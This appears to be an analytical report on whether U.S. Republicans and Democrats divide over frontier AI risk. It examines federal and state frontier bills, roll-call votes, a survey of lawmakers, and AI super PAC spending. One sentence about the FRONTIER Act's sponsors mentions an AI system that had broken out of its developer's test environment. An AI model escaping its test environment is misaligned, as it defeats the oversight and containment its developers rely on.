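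Trump then acted without Congress, in an executive order of December 11, 2025. The order told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. It threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws, and called for a proposal that Congress could pass. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the administration still needed either judges or Congress to agree.

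The White House published its framework in March 2026. According to Biometric Update, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" but to let states protect children and consumers and prosecute fraud. It also argued that states should not regulate AI development at all, because development crosses state lines and affects national security.

This made positions on preemption a better indicator of views on AI risk. The 2025 moratorium covered nearly everything a state might do about AI, so a senator could oppose it because of deepfakes alone. Laws on how companies develop models are a much smaller group, which includes the state laws on catastrophic risk.

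### The House bills

In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Two more members of each party joined them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish a plan for assessing and managing catastrophic risk. The draft defined this as a foreseeable risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in property damage. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Cybersecurity Dive adds that licensed outside auditors would check whether companies followed their plans and whether the plans were adequate.

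In return, the draft would have blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still have regulated how people use AI. Federal rules would have replaced the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, though state attorneys general could have helped enforce the federal rules.

The House Democratic commission on AI rejected the draft, saying it "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not serve as a basis for talks. Roll Call reported that Ted Lieu, one of the commission's leaders, said the statement represented only the commission's position. Republican leaders did not clearly support the draft either. Scalise favored preemption but said he would look to the Energy and Commerce Committee, not Obernolte, for an AI bill.

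Some of the draft's critics were among the people most worried about AI risk. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but opposed it because of preemption. The research group LawAI called it the best federal framework for frontier AI to date but thought Congress should not pass it as written. A member of Congress could therefore vote against such a bill because they think the danger is imaginary or because they think the bill does too little about it.

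The same six members introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23. Rep. Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out three tiers of duties, each of which includes the ones below it:

- Any company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks when it deploys it, and must report critical safety incidents to the government.
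- A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for an independent audit every year.
- A company with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending must also give a licensed outside body continuing access to its records. If that body finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce.

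The secretary could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only with a new finding. The company could challenge the order in court. Fines for defying an order would reach $10 million per violation per day. This is much tougher than the voluntary framework of June 2026 or the test reports Biden required.

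The FRONTIER Act would override fewer kinds of state law than the draft. It would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers about transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, but would not affect laws about children, the use of AI or the states' own purchases. But the summary gives no end date for this preemption. Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, had been uneasy about the June draft but welcomed the narrower version, in comments that Capitol Releases reproduces.

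The sponsors' reasons for supporting the FRONTIER Act did not divide neatly by party, judging by their statements in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, pointed to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's test environment that week. Scott Peters, a California Democrat, wanted to avoid a "fifty-state patchwork," a phrase Republicans and industry use more often. In September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed only six sponsors and no action since the bill was referred to two committees on its first day.

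In November 2026, House members put forward proposals that would keep stronger state laws in force. A vote on one of these proposals would be easier to interpret than a vote on the FRONTIER Act, because members would not have to weigh a new federal duty against losing a state one.

### The Senate plan

Three senators have been negotiating their own frontier bill: John Thune, the Republican majority leader; Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Their draft would give developers of the most advanced models a duty of care, requiring them to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026), which relays reporting by Reuters. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could appeal to a federal court. The draft would also override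 state AI laws.

Thune's views matter to the negotiations because he controls the Senate floor. In September he told reporters that guardrails on frontier models "make sense to me," on the same day that Trump posted that AI needs no guardrail except a strong president. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) also quotes him urging a "light touch" and noting that some people always describe the worst case. The top Senate Republican thus disagreed openly with the president about whether to legislate, but shared some of his doubts about the warnings.

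Still, the senators had published no text by mid-September, Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*. Senators can support a bill on catastrophic risk in principle for a long time without having to vote on one. Gold also reported that they disagreed over how far to go. One dispute was over who would run the safety tests, and Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test their models. Cruz had canceled a committee session on AI before the August recess, and described his own aim as preventing biological and nuclear threats.

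In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced a bill requiring developers to submit advanced models to a federal testing program before release. A year later John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to seek unanimous consent for a bill requiring an AI "kill switch" controlled by the companies. A single objection can block such a request, and a bill that passes this way has no roll-call vote. Kennedy told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that a broader AI bill would be impossible before the midterms and unlikely in the weeks after them.

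### A lopsided vote on electricity

The only AI-related bill to get a recorded House vote in September 2026 was about electricity costs. It would require states to consider rules that make data centers pay for the grid upgrades they need, but states could reject those rules. The House passed it 417 to 3, according to Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026). The three opponents, Summer Lee, Rashida Tlaib and Delia Ramirez, are all Democrats. At least 200 Democrats voted, so support differed between the parties by at most 1.5 percentage points.

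Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the senior Democrat on the Senate's energy committee, said the bill "does nothing to meaningfully address" rising costs. That weakness probably helps explain why it was so easy to support. Even a stronger bill on power costs would not help show whether the parties divide over AI risk.

| Proposal | Sponsors or negotiators | Main duties | Effect on state law | Status |
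|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | 3 Republicans, 3 Democrats | Safety plans and outside audits | Blocks laws on AI development for three years | Discussion draft, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | The same six | Tiered reports and audits, emergency orders | Blocks new state duties on catastrophic-risk reporting and audits | In committee when last listed, September 2026 |
| Thune-Klobuchar plan | 2 Republicans, 1 Democrat | Duty of care, power to block models | Overrides state AI laws | No text by mid-September 2026 |
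| Data center costs | Republican lead sponsor, with 35 Republican and 7 Democratic cosponsors | States must consider cost rules | States may decline the rules | Passed the House, September 2026 |

### A survey of 256 members

With so few useful votes, another approach is to classify members by their public statements and the bills they have proposed. Anusha Mathur of NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, did this for as many members as possible in about June 2026. Mathur usually labeled members "critical" if they had sponsored AI safeguards or spoken skeptically about AI, and "positive" if they had called for deregulation to advance AI. Those in the middle were "mixed."

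Mathur found enough material on 256 representatives and senators, a little under half of Congress. The article lists 134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents, which adds up to 255, so one of the numbers is slightly off. Mathur then emailed every member to ask whether the label was right. Ten gave interviews and 38 more sent statements.

| | Positive | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | Nearly 70% | Less than 15% |
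| Democrats | Less than 15% | Nearly 60% |

The party gap is therefore at least about 55 points for "positive" and about 45 for "critical." If these were votes, only the gap for "positive" would pass the 50-point threshold.

The second figure depends on members' replies to Mathur's email. The first version of the database had 12 more Democrats in the critical group, but many of their press offices objected that "critical" was too simple. Dave Min, a California Democrat, had warned at a roundtable that AI's effects could lead to "a revolution." After the email, he sent a statement that also praised AI's exciting innovations, and Mathur moved him to "mixed." Twelve is about 9 percent of the 134 Democrats, so the gap on "critical" was probably about 54 points before the changes. Only one Democrat objected to the "positive" label, and the only Republican request was to move a member from "mixed"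 to "positive."

The Democrats who asked for the recoding may really have mixed views, in which case the first version exaggerated the party divide. Or they may hold critical views and not want to be known for them, perhaps because of the industry's campaign money. Either way, Democrats in Congress seemed less comfortable with an anti-AI label than Republicans were with a pro-AI one.

The larger problem is that the survey measures attitudes to AI in general. Mathur's example of a positive statement is an article by Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, supporting easier permits for AI infrastructure, and the critical example is a warning about privacy from Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat. A member could agree with both and have no opinion about catastrophic risk, or could be enthusiastic about AI and still want outside audits of frontier models, as Obernolte seems to. The survey also covers only members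 who had said or proposed something about AI, and one person did the coding.

Mathur's survey gives good reason to think that Republicans' and Democrats' instincts about regulating AI have moved apart. In 2024 a House task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats agreed on 85 recommendations. By 2026 members from both parties were describing a divide. Troy Downing, a Montana Republican, told Mathur that Democrats want "a heavier hand in regulation," and Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, thought Trump's hands-off approach had set Congress back. But none of the Republicans Mathur spoke to opposed all regulation, and the survey came before the September warnings from AI companies. Its results are best treated as a forecast of how members might vote if leaders presented a frontier bill as ordinary business regulation.

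### What leaders keep off the floor

Roll calls are a biased sample of what Congress disagrees about, because the majority's leaders choose most of them. These leaders prefer to schedule bills that unite their party or that nearly everyone supports, and they have much less reason to schedule bills that would publicly divide their members.

Suppose 90 percent of Democrats and half of Republicans would vote for a frontier bill. The bill would pass easily, with a party gap of 40 points. But a Republican leader might keep it off the floor to avoid a fight within the party, so there would be no recorded vote. If Republican support later fell to 10 percent and Democrats had won a majority, they might call a vote to embarrass Republicans. The first recorded vote would then show an 80-point gap, although half of it had existed before Republican support fell.

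House leaders brought up the data center bill under suspension of the rules, a procedure that limits debate and requires a two-thirds majority. They normally use it for bills they expect to pass comfortably, so a lopsided vote with a small party gap was likely from the start.

Cosponsorship can reveal support for a bill that never reaches the floor, but it is voluntary, and a member who hasn't signed may be opposed, undecided or busy. Sponsors also often recruit in pairs, one member from each party, to keep a bill balanced, so the three-to-three split on the FRONTIER Act reflects its sponsors' decision more than opinion in the House. If another 60 members joined and 50 of them came from one party, the split would be more informative, but it could still mislead. The data center bill had five times as many Republican cosponsors as Democratic ones, and then almost every Democrat voted for it.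 Many of its Republican cosponsors were in close races and probably wanted their names on a bill about electricity prices.

Committee votes come earlier and can separate questions that a final vote combines. The Energy and Commerce Committee's 52–0 vote in June matched what the House later did on data center costs. If the committee took up a frontier AI bill, members could offer separate amendments to remove preemption and the emergency orders. Votes on those amendments would be better evidence of party division than the vote on final passage. But the chair decides which bills the committee considers, and the committee's members are not typical of the House.

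### The reading, and what could change it

Votes on AI risk are *not sorted* as of December 2026, mostly because of a lack of suitable votes. The threshold requires stand-alone bills, which excludes both the House budget vote and the 99–1 vote on an amendment to the same package. The data center bill concerned a different dispute. The classification is therefore weak evidence that the parties agree. The NOTUS survey suggests a split, but the mixed sponsorship of the frontier bills suggests otherwise.

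Democrats won control of both chambers in the November 2026 midterms and take over in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then expire, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act will have to reintroduce it under Democratic committee chairs. Democratic leaders will be able to schedule the votes that Republican leaders avoided, and they will have a motive to choose bills that unite Democrats and are awkward for Republicans. Party-line votes will therefore become more likely even if nobody's opinion of AI risk changes.

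The most useful early test would be a House vote on a frontier bill that does not preempt state laws. If almost all Democrats vote for it, the party gap will exceed 50 points only if more than half of Republicans vote against it. A bill that combines safety duties with preemption would be a poorer test, since some Democrats might oppose the preemption and some Republicans the duties. Those votes could offset each other, leaving a small gap even if the parties disagreed about almost everything in the bill. A bill with preemption but few duties could split the parties as the 2015 bill on genetically modified food did, even though Democratic and Republican voters were equally worried about the food.

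Most bills need 60 votes to end debate in the Senate. Democrats need at least 51 seats for control, because the Republican vice president breaks ties, so if they all voted together they would need at most nine Republicans. Nine would be 18 percent of the 49 Republican senators. A frontier AI bill could therefore get through the Senate with a party gap of 82 points, and news reports would probably still call it bipartisan.

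Trump could veto any bill Congress passes, though he may not want to. Thune thinks the president is "not really dug in" against guardrails (Kight, 2026, *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*). Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber. In a Senate of 51 Democrats and 49 Republicans, if every Democrat voted to override, 16 Republicans would have to join them. An override could therefore succeed even if the shares of Democrats and Republicans in favor differed by as much as 67 percentage points.

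An override vote is a poor measure of sorting by itself, because Republicans who like the bill may still not want to defy their president. It would be more useful to compare it with the earlier vote on the bill, since nearly the same members would be voting on identical text and the main change would be the veto, a very clear party cue. If 20 Republican senators voted to pass a frontier bill and only 8 voted to override the veto, the cue would probably account for most of the 12 who switched. If all 20 voted to override, Republican support for safety duties would be much firmer than the party's current statements suggest. The two votes should count only once toward the threshold because they concern one bill, and a reading of *sorted* would still require a second bill.

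## Do state legislatures divide by party on frontier AI bills?

Unlike Congress, state legislatures have voted on stand-alone frontier bills, and the party split has varied by state. In June 2025, Republicans in New York's Assembly split almost evenly on one bill. That September, Democrats in California's Assembly voted unanimously for another, and most of the Republicans who voted opposed it. In May 2026, nobody in the Illinois House voted against a stricter bill.

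### A survey from before ChatGPT

Jacobson and colleagues emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 to ask for their views on AI. They heard back from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2 percent. Republicans made up 65 percent of the sample but only 54 percent of all state legislators, and nobody from California took part.

| View | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
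| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% | 6 points |
| Government should formally regulate AI | 67% | 38% | 29 points |
| Risks outweigh benefits in self-driving cars | 28% | 31% | 3 points |
| Risks outweigh benefits in product and news recommendations | 53% | 48% | 5 points |
| Risks outweigh benefits in automating labor | 30% | 18% | 12 points |
| Risks outweigh benefits in policing | 51% | 18% | 33 points |
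| Risks outweigh benefits in autonomous weapons | 65% | 29% | 36 points |

Legislators in both parties were about equally worried about AI, and 65 percent of the whole sample wanted to start regulating it right away. The parties disagreed about how forceful government should be, and about police and military uses, where they already had different views.

These figures are rough because the sample had only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. Even if the sample had been random, the true gap on formal regulation could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 46 points, rather than the 29 measured. The true gap on social and ethical risks could be 20 points rather than 6. Legislators who answer an unsolicited survey about AI may also be unusually interested in the subject.

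The survey had no questions about catastrophic risk. It came almost a year before the release of ChatGPT, and its definition of AI mentioned spam filters and skin cancer diagnosis. Legislators who worried about "social and ethical risks" were probably thinking of privacy or discrimination. The survey shows that the parties disagreed about regulation before frontier bills existed, but gives little evidence of whether they disagreed about AI risk.

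### Four triggers

Jacobson and colleagues also studied how five state AI laws passed between 2019 and 2022. They identified four choices that can turn a new issue into a party dispute: how a bill's supporters define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who testifies, and which existing policy area the bill is made part of.

Idaho's 2019 law shows how defining a problem differently can affect support for a bill. The law covers computer tools that help courts decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The first version required proof that the tools were free of bias, but some opponents denied that the tools were racially biased. The sponsor, a Republican named Chaney, began to stress transparency instead, arguing that the public should at least be able to see how the tools worked. The amended bill dropped the proof requirement and passed the Republican-dominated legislature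 unanimously.

In Illinois, Republican opposition depended on the policy tool. In 2019, legislators from both parties supported a bill that made employers notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyze video interviews. Two years later, an amendment made some employers that used AI to select interviewees report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. A small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it, although it had no enforcement provisions and one Republican supporter called it "dipping our toe in the water."

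Colorado's 2021 bill on discrimination in insurance pricing passed on a party-line vote, but Republicans split on a 2022 bill to restrict facial recognition by police and schools, which was arguably stricter. The two bills also drew very different witnesses. Ten insurance associations, two chambers of commerce and two insurance agents opposed the 2021 bill or asked for radical changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. No academics testified on it. Six academics supported the 2022 bill, and only two industry witnesses opposed it.

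The facial recognition bill did not become a simple argument about crime because it covered schools as well as the police. Jacobson and colleagues use the term "subsystem shopping" for this tactic, in which supporters attach a bill to whichever policy area has the most favorable politics.

The cases illustrate the four triggers but are weak tests of them. In Colorado, the problem, the tool, the witnesses and the policy area all changed between 2021 and 2022, so nobody can tell which change won over some Republicans. Witnesses may also appear because of party conflict, since insurers have more reason to testify when they expect allies on the committee.

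Jacobson and colleagues also acknowledge that they studied only enacted laws, so their sample excludes bills that failed because the parties disagreed. Colorado's insurance bill passed because Democrats controlled the legislature, and it would probably have died under divided control. The sample therefore probably makes early AI policy look more bipartisan than it was.

If the triggers work as described, the parties should divide little over a frontier bill that addresses a new danger and requires companies only to disclose information, and more over one that imposes tougher duties. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that early agreement on mild measures was a "pseudo-consensus," because Democrats may have seen them as a first step and Republicans as a way to avoid stricter ones.

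### California's two bills

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, wrote both of California's frontier bills. The first, SB 1047, would have required companies that spent $100 million to train a model, or $10 million to modify one, to test whether it could enable critical harm to society. The Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May 2024 and the Assembly 48 to 15 that August, according to CalMatters (2024), which gives no party breakdown. Republicans held fewer than a quarter of the Assembly's seats, so the 48 to 15 vote could have split almost entirely along party lines or hardly at all.

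Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047. In his veto message, quoted in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe." He objected that the bill was not based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. Democrats on both sides of the dispute accepted that AI posed risks but disagreed about how to regulate them. Overriding the veto would have taken 54 votes in the Assembly, six more than the bill had received.

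Newsom then appointed a group of experts, and Wiener based SB 53 on their recommendations. The final version requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and very light-touch. The bill therefore seemed likely to win over some Republicans.

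The California Senate passed SB 53 by 37 to 0 in May 2025, with all ten Republicans in favor (California Legislature, 2025). But the bill then covered only whistleblower protections and plans for a public computing cluster for researchers and startups. Senator Scott Wiener added the requirements for safety frameworks and incident reports later, while the bill was in the Assembly. The unanimous vote is therefore poor evidence that Republicans supported safety duties for AI companies.

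The final version of SB 53 won less Republican support than the earlier one. In September the Assembly passed it 59 to 7. California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2025) shows that Democrats voted 55 to 0 in favor and Republicans 7 to 4 against, a gap of 64 percentage points in support. The Senate then approved the Assembly's changes 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). If no Democratic senator voted no, as in the Assembly, the eight opponents were all Republicans who had voted for the earlier version, and the gap in the Senate was at least 80 points.

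The Senate's two votes fit the idea that tougher rules divide the parties, since the bill had changed and most of the senators were the same. But Congress had also debated a ban on state AI laws that summer, and the new president had set out his policy. The safety duties are probably the main reason the bill lost votes, but that can't be proved from the timing.

The party gap in the Assembly also depends on how we count the nine Republicans who did not vote. A California bill needs a majority of all members to pass, so not voting has the same effect as voting no. If we count every member, 92 percent of Democrats and 20 percent of Republicans supported SB 53, a gap of 72 points. But only 35 percent of Republicans voted against it, so the party was hardly unified in opposition.

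Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, an AI safety law, on September 29, 2025. The title of his office's announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), presents the law as good for business, a message a Republican governor could also have used.

### New York and Illinois

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 was tougher than SB 53. PRIA's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models* explains that large developers would have to write a safety plan before deploying a frontier model, report safety incidents within 72 hours, and have safeguards against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Critical harm means at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or about $1 billion in damage. Fines would be up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million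 for later ones.

The Senate passed the bill 58 to 1, and the only opponent was a Democrat. On the same day, Assembly Democrats voted 95 to 0 in favor and Assembly Republicans 24 to 22. The gap in support between the parties was 3 points in the Senate and 48 in the Assembly. The bill had Republican cosponsors in both chambers, so they do not explain the difference. Senate Republicans may have paid it less attention in the end-of-session rush of votes, or they may have liked it more.

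Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed the bill in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it. The version the Senate passed in January 2026 covers large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was passed by Senate* (2026). The maximum fine for a first violation is now $1 million, a tenth of the original amount, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). In both New York and California, the final law was weaker than the bill legislators first passed, even though the governor's party controlled the legislature. When Alex Bores, the Assembly Democrat who wrote the New York bill, later ran for Congress, the AI industry spent money against him.

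Illinois went further than either state. SB 315 requires large frontier developers to publish plans for catastrophic risks and pay for an independent audit every year, the first such requirement in any state, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The House passed the bill 110 to 0 and the Senate passed it 52 to 5, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Illinois Clears Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker, a Democrat, signed it in July 2026.

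SB 315 had the toughest tools of these bills but not the widest party gap. The positions of witnesses and lobbyists may explain why. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill, the Daily Herald reported, so a Republican could vote for it without opposing the country's best-known AI companies. Senate Republicans had also asked for some of the amendments, according to WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. One opponent objected that the bill relied on subjective safety judgments without national standards, but this did not become the Republican position.

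The Illinois House vote came more than five months after President Trump's executive order against state AI laws. Democrats held 78 seats, so at least 32 Republicans must have voted yes. If the order had set a firm party line, some of those Republicans would probably have voted no.

| Vote | Democrats, yes–no | Republicans, yes–no | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California Senate, May 2024 | 32–1 in total | | Unclear from the total |
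| SB 1047, California Assembly, August 2024 | 48–15 in total, as first reported | | Unclear from the total |
| SB 53, California Senate, early version, May 2025 | 27–0 | 10–0 | 0 points |
| SB 53, California Assembly, September 2025 | 55–0 | 4–7 | 63.6 points |
| SB 53, California Senate, final version, September 2025 | 29–8 in total | | At least 80 points if no Democrat voted no |
| RAISE Act, New York Senate, June 2025 | 37–1 | 21–0 | 2.6 points, with Republicans more in favor |
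| RAISE Act, New York Assembly, June 2025 | 95–0 | 24–22 | 47.8 points |
| SB 315, Illinois Senate, May 2026 | 52–5 in total | | At most about 29 points |
| SB 315, Illinois House, May 2026 | 110–0 in total | | 0 points |

The Illinois Senate has 40 Democrats and 19 Republicans. The gap between the parties would be widest if every Democrat voted yes and all five no votes came from Republicans. In that case, the Republicans who voted would have supported the bill 12 to 5.

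All of these Republicans were in the minority, and their votes could not have stopped a bill that Democrats agreed on. They could therefore vote yes to look responsible, or no in protest, without changing the outcome. A vote in a chamber that Republicans control would be better evidence.

### Is this just the usual fight over regulation?

A wide party gap on a frontier bill could reflect views on AI risk, or just Republicans' dislike of new rules for business. Comparing the vote with others in the same chamber at about the same time is one way to check. The Assembly voted on all six of these bills on September 12 and 13, 2025.

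| Bill | Democrats, yes–no | Republicans, yes–no | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1043, consumer protection | 60–0 | 17–0 | 0 points |
| SB 404, hazardous waste | 52–0 | 13–1 | 7.1 points |
| AB 963, public works | 59–0 | 7–6 | 46.2 points |
| SB 53, frontier AI | 55–0 | 4–7 | 63.6 points |
| AB 45, privacy | 58–0 | 3–12 | 80 points |
| SB 63, transportation | 46–0 | 0–20 | 100 points |

Disputes over taxes and abortion may explain the wide party gaps on SB 63, which allows a regional tax for public transit, and AB 45, which protects data about people who visit family planning clinics. AB 1043, which makes app stores and operating systems pass on users' age ranges, is a better comparison for SB 53 because it also regulates large technology companies. Republicans supported it, and none voted no, so they did not oppose every rule for that industry.

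SB 53 falls within the ordinary range for this chamber. It divided the parties more than the hazardous waste and public works bills did, but less than two of the other bills. The party gap on SB 53 is therefore weak evidence of a dispute over AI risk itself. But five other bills from two days at the end of a session are not a representative sample, and a longer list might change this conclusion.

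No Assembly Democrat voted against any of the six bills, so the gap between the parties on each bill depends only on how Republicans voted.

The New York comparison is rougher because the available counts do not separate the parties. In June 2026 the Senate voted 41 to 19 for a bill requiring employers to disclose pay and benefits (New York State Senate, 2026). Two months earlier, a bill to suspend the licenses of businesses involved in wage theft had passed 53 to 6. The RAISE Act had only one opponent in the same legislative session. If most opponents of the two labor bills were Republicans, as seems likely, fewer Senate Republicans opposed the frontier AI bill than opposed ordinary rules for employers.

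On the day it passed the RAISE Act, the New York Senate also passed S 1169, a bill on discrimination by high-risk AI systems. FastDemocracy's *Relates to the development and use of certain artificial intelligence systems* (2025) lists 51 yes votes, several from Republicans, compared with 58 for the RAISE Act. The difference is small, but it is in the direction the Idaho and Illinois cases would suggest, with more agreement on a new danger than on discrimination.

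### Republican-led states

California, New York and Illinois are the only states with frontier AI laws, and Democrats control the legislature and the governor's office in all three. Democrats had such control in fewer than a third of the states, so this is unlikely to be a coincidence. But party is probably only part of the explanation, because these are also three of the largest states, and California and New York have many AI companies and workers.

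Republican-led states have passed AI laws, but mostly on subjects other than frontier AI. According to Jacobson and colleagues' list of early laws, Utah created a technology initiative in higher education in 2020, and Alabama set up an AI council in 2021. In 2022, Alabama barred police from arresting someone based on facial recognition alone. Of the six laws from 2019 to 2022 that imposed new rules, the two from Republican-led states covered courts and police, while all three that regulated private companies came from Illinois and Colorado. Texas went further in 2025 with a law sponsored by Republican Giovanni Capriglione, but it mainly targets harmful uses of AI, such as encouraging suicide, rather than the development of frontier models.

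Utah came closest to a frontier law. In 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican member of its House, sponsored HB 286, which would have required frontier developers to publish safety plans. The White House opposed the bill, and it did not become law. Fiefia's sponsorship shows that a Republican in a safely Republican state could think a frontier bill worth proposing. The White House gave Utah Republicans a clear cue to oppose it, but many bills fail without pressure from Washington, so the outcome alone does not show that they followed the cue.

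### The reading for the states

State votes on frontier AI bills are *partly sorted* as of December 2026. The final version of SB 53 is the only frontier bill known to have divided the parties by 50 points or more. The RAISE Act came close in one chamber but had almost no gap in the other, and SB 315 stayed well below 50 points in both. If SB 1047 also divided California's parties by 50 points or more, California alone would count as *sorted*, which requires a gap that large on two successive bills.

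The most recent bill divided the parties least, although it was one of the strictest. This doesn't establish a trend toward agreement, because the votes took place in different states and Illinois Republicans may differ from California Republicans. A second frontier bill in the same chamber would be a better test. If California's Assembly voted on annual audits like those in Illinois, with the AI companies in support, the vote would show whether Republicans there objected to safety duties in general or mainly to rules that the industry had not endorsed.

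## Is AI campaign money moving toward one party?

The two main networks of AI super PACs leaned toward opposite parties in the 2026 elections, but neither passed the 75 percent threshold. Leading the Future, which wants light federal rules that override state laws, devoted about 65 percent of its spending in support of candidates to Republicans. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, devoted about 72 percent to Democrats. One Democratic primary in New York accounts for most of each network's lean.

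### Two networks with the same structure

The Leading the Future network launched in August 2025 with plans to back friendly candidates in both parties, according to Fortune (2025). Its lead committee funds Think Big, which spends in Democratic races, and American Mission, which spends in Republican ones. An affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, campaigns against stricter regulation. Late in the 2026 campaign, the network added Building the Future, a super PAC for candidates who support data centers. Transformer's *Building the Future* lists $2.51 million in spending by the super PAC, all of it for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina.

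Public First started a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Citation Needed's *Public First* describes a similar structure, with separate groups backing each party. Jobs and Democracy PAC, led by former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, backs Democrats, while Defending Our Values, led by former Republican congressman Chris Stewart, backs Republicans. Their parent organization is a nonprofit called Public First Action.

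Some newer groups have closer ties to one party. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, backs a nonprofit called Innovation Council Action. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* reports that the group planned to score lawmakers on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help. Very few Democrats would score well. But Transformer's *What’s happened to MAGA’s $100m AI push?* found no record, as of mid-2026, of the group spending money on federal elections. On the other side, Democratic organizers founded Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC for tech workers who want strong safety rules. It had only about $400,000 at the end of June.

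Meta works mostly at the state level. *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an online tracker, lists two Meta committees that were dormant in late June, with $65 million between them.

### Donors, known and unknown

Four people gave about 93 percent of Leading the Future's disclosed money. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million between them. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* puts the total raised by the network's super PACs at $80.8 million.

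Public First's money is harder to trace because its two party arms got most of their money from Public First Action, a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors. According to Transformer's *Jobs and Democracy PAC* and *Defending Our Values PAC*, the arms raised $29.2 million through September, including about $23.3 million, or 80 percent, from the nonprofit. Among the known donors, Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave $1 million to Public First's lead super PAC, and several of the company's employees gave six-figure sums. Jan Leike, an Anthropic researcher, also gave $100,000 to each of the party arms.

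Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million early in 2026 and is its only disclosed donor. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given the nonprofit millions of dollars on the condition that it not spend the money on elections. If the nonprofit met that condition, other donors paid for the election ads, and the public does not know who they were.

Leading the Future has undisclosed money too. By April 2026 it said it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, while its super PACs had reported about $76 million to the Federal Election Commission (FEC) through March. The difference could be gifts to nonprofits and state committees, or unpaid pledges.

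According to NOTUS, a nonprofit can run ads that praise or criticize a candidate's record on AI without disclosing its donors, as long as it avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat." The calculation below excludes this spending. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog group, complained to the FEC that Think Big and American Mission were paying suppliers through shell companies (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026). That would hide who made the ads, but the filings still list the candidate each payment helped or opposed, so the party shares should be unaffected.

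### The calculation

Super PACs must report to the FEC how much they spend to support or oppose each candidate. The share of a network's supportive spending that went to Republicans is:

Republican share = support for Republicans ÷ (support for Republicans + support for Democrats)

As of November 22, 2026, Leading the Future had spent $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.3 million supporting Democrats, so 65 percent went toward Republicans. As of December 1, Public First had spent $7.0 million supporting Republicans and $17.9 million supporting Democrats, so 72 percent went toward Democrats. These figures exclude spending against candidates.

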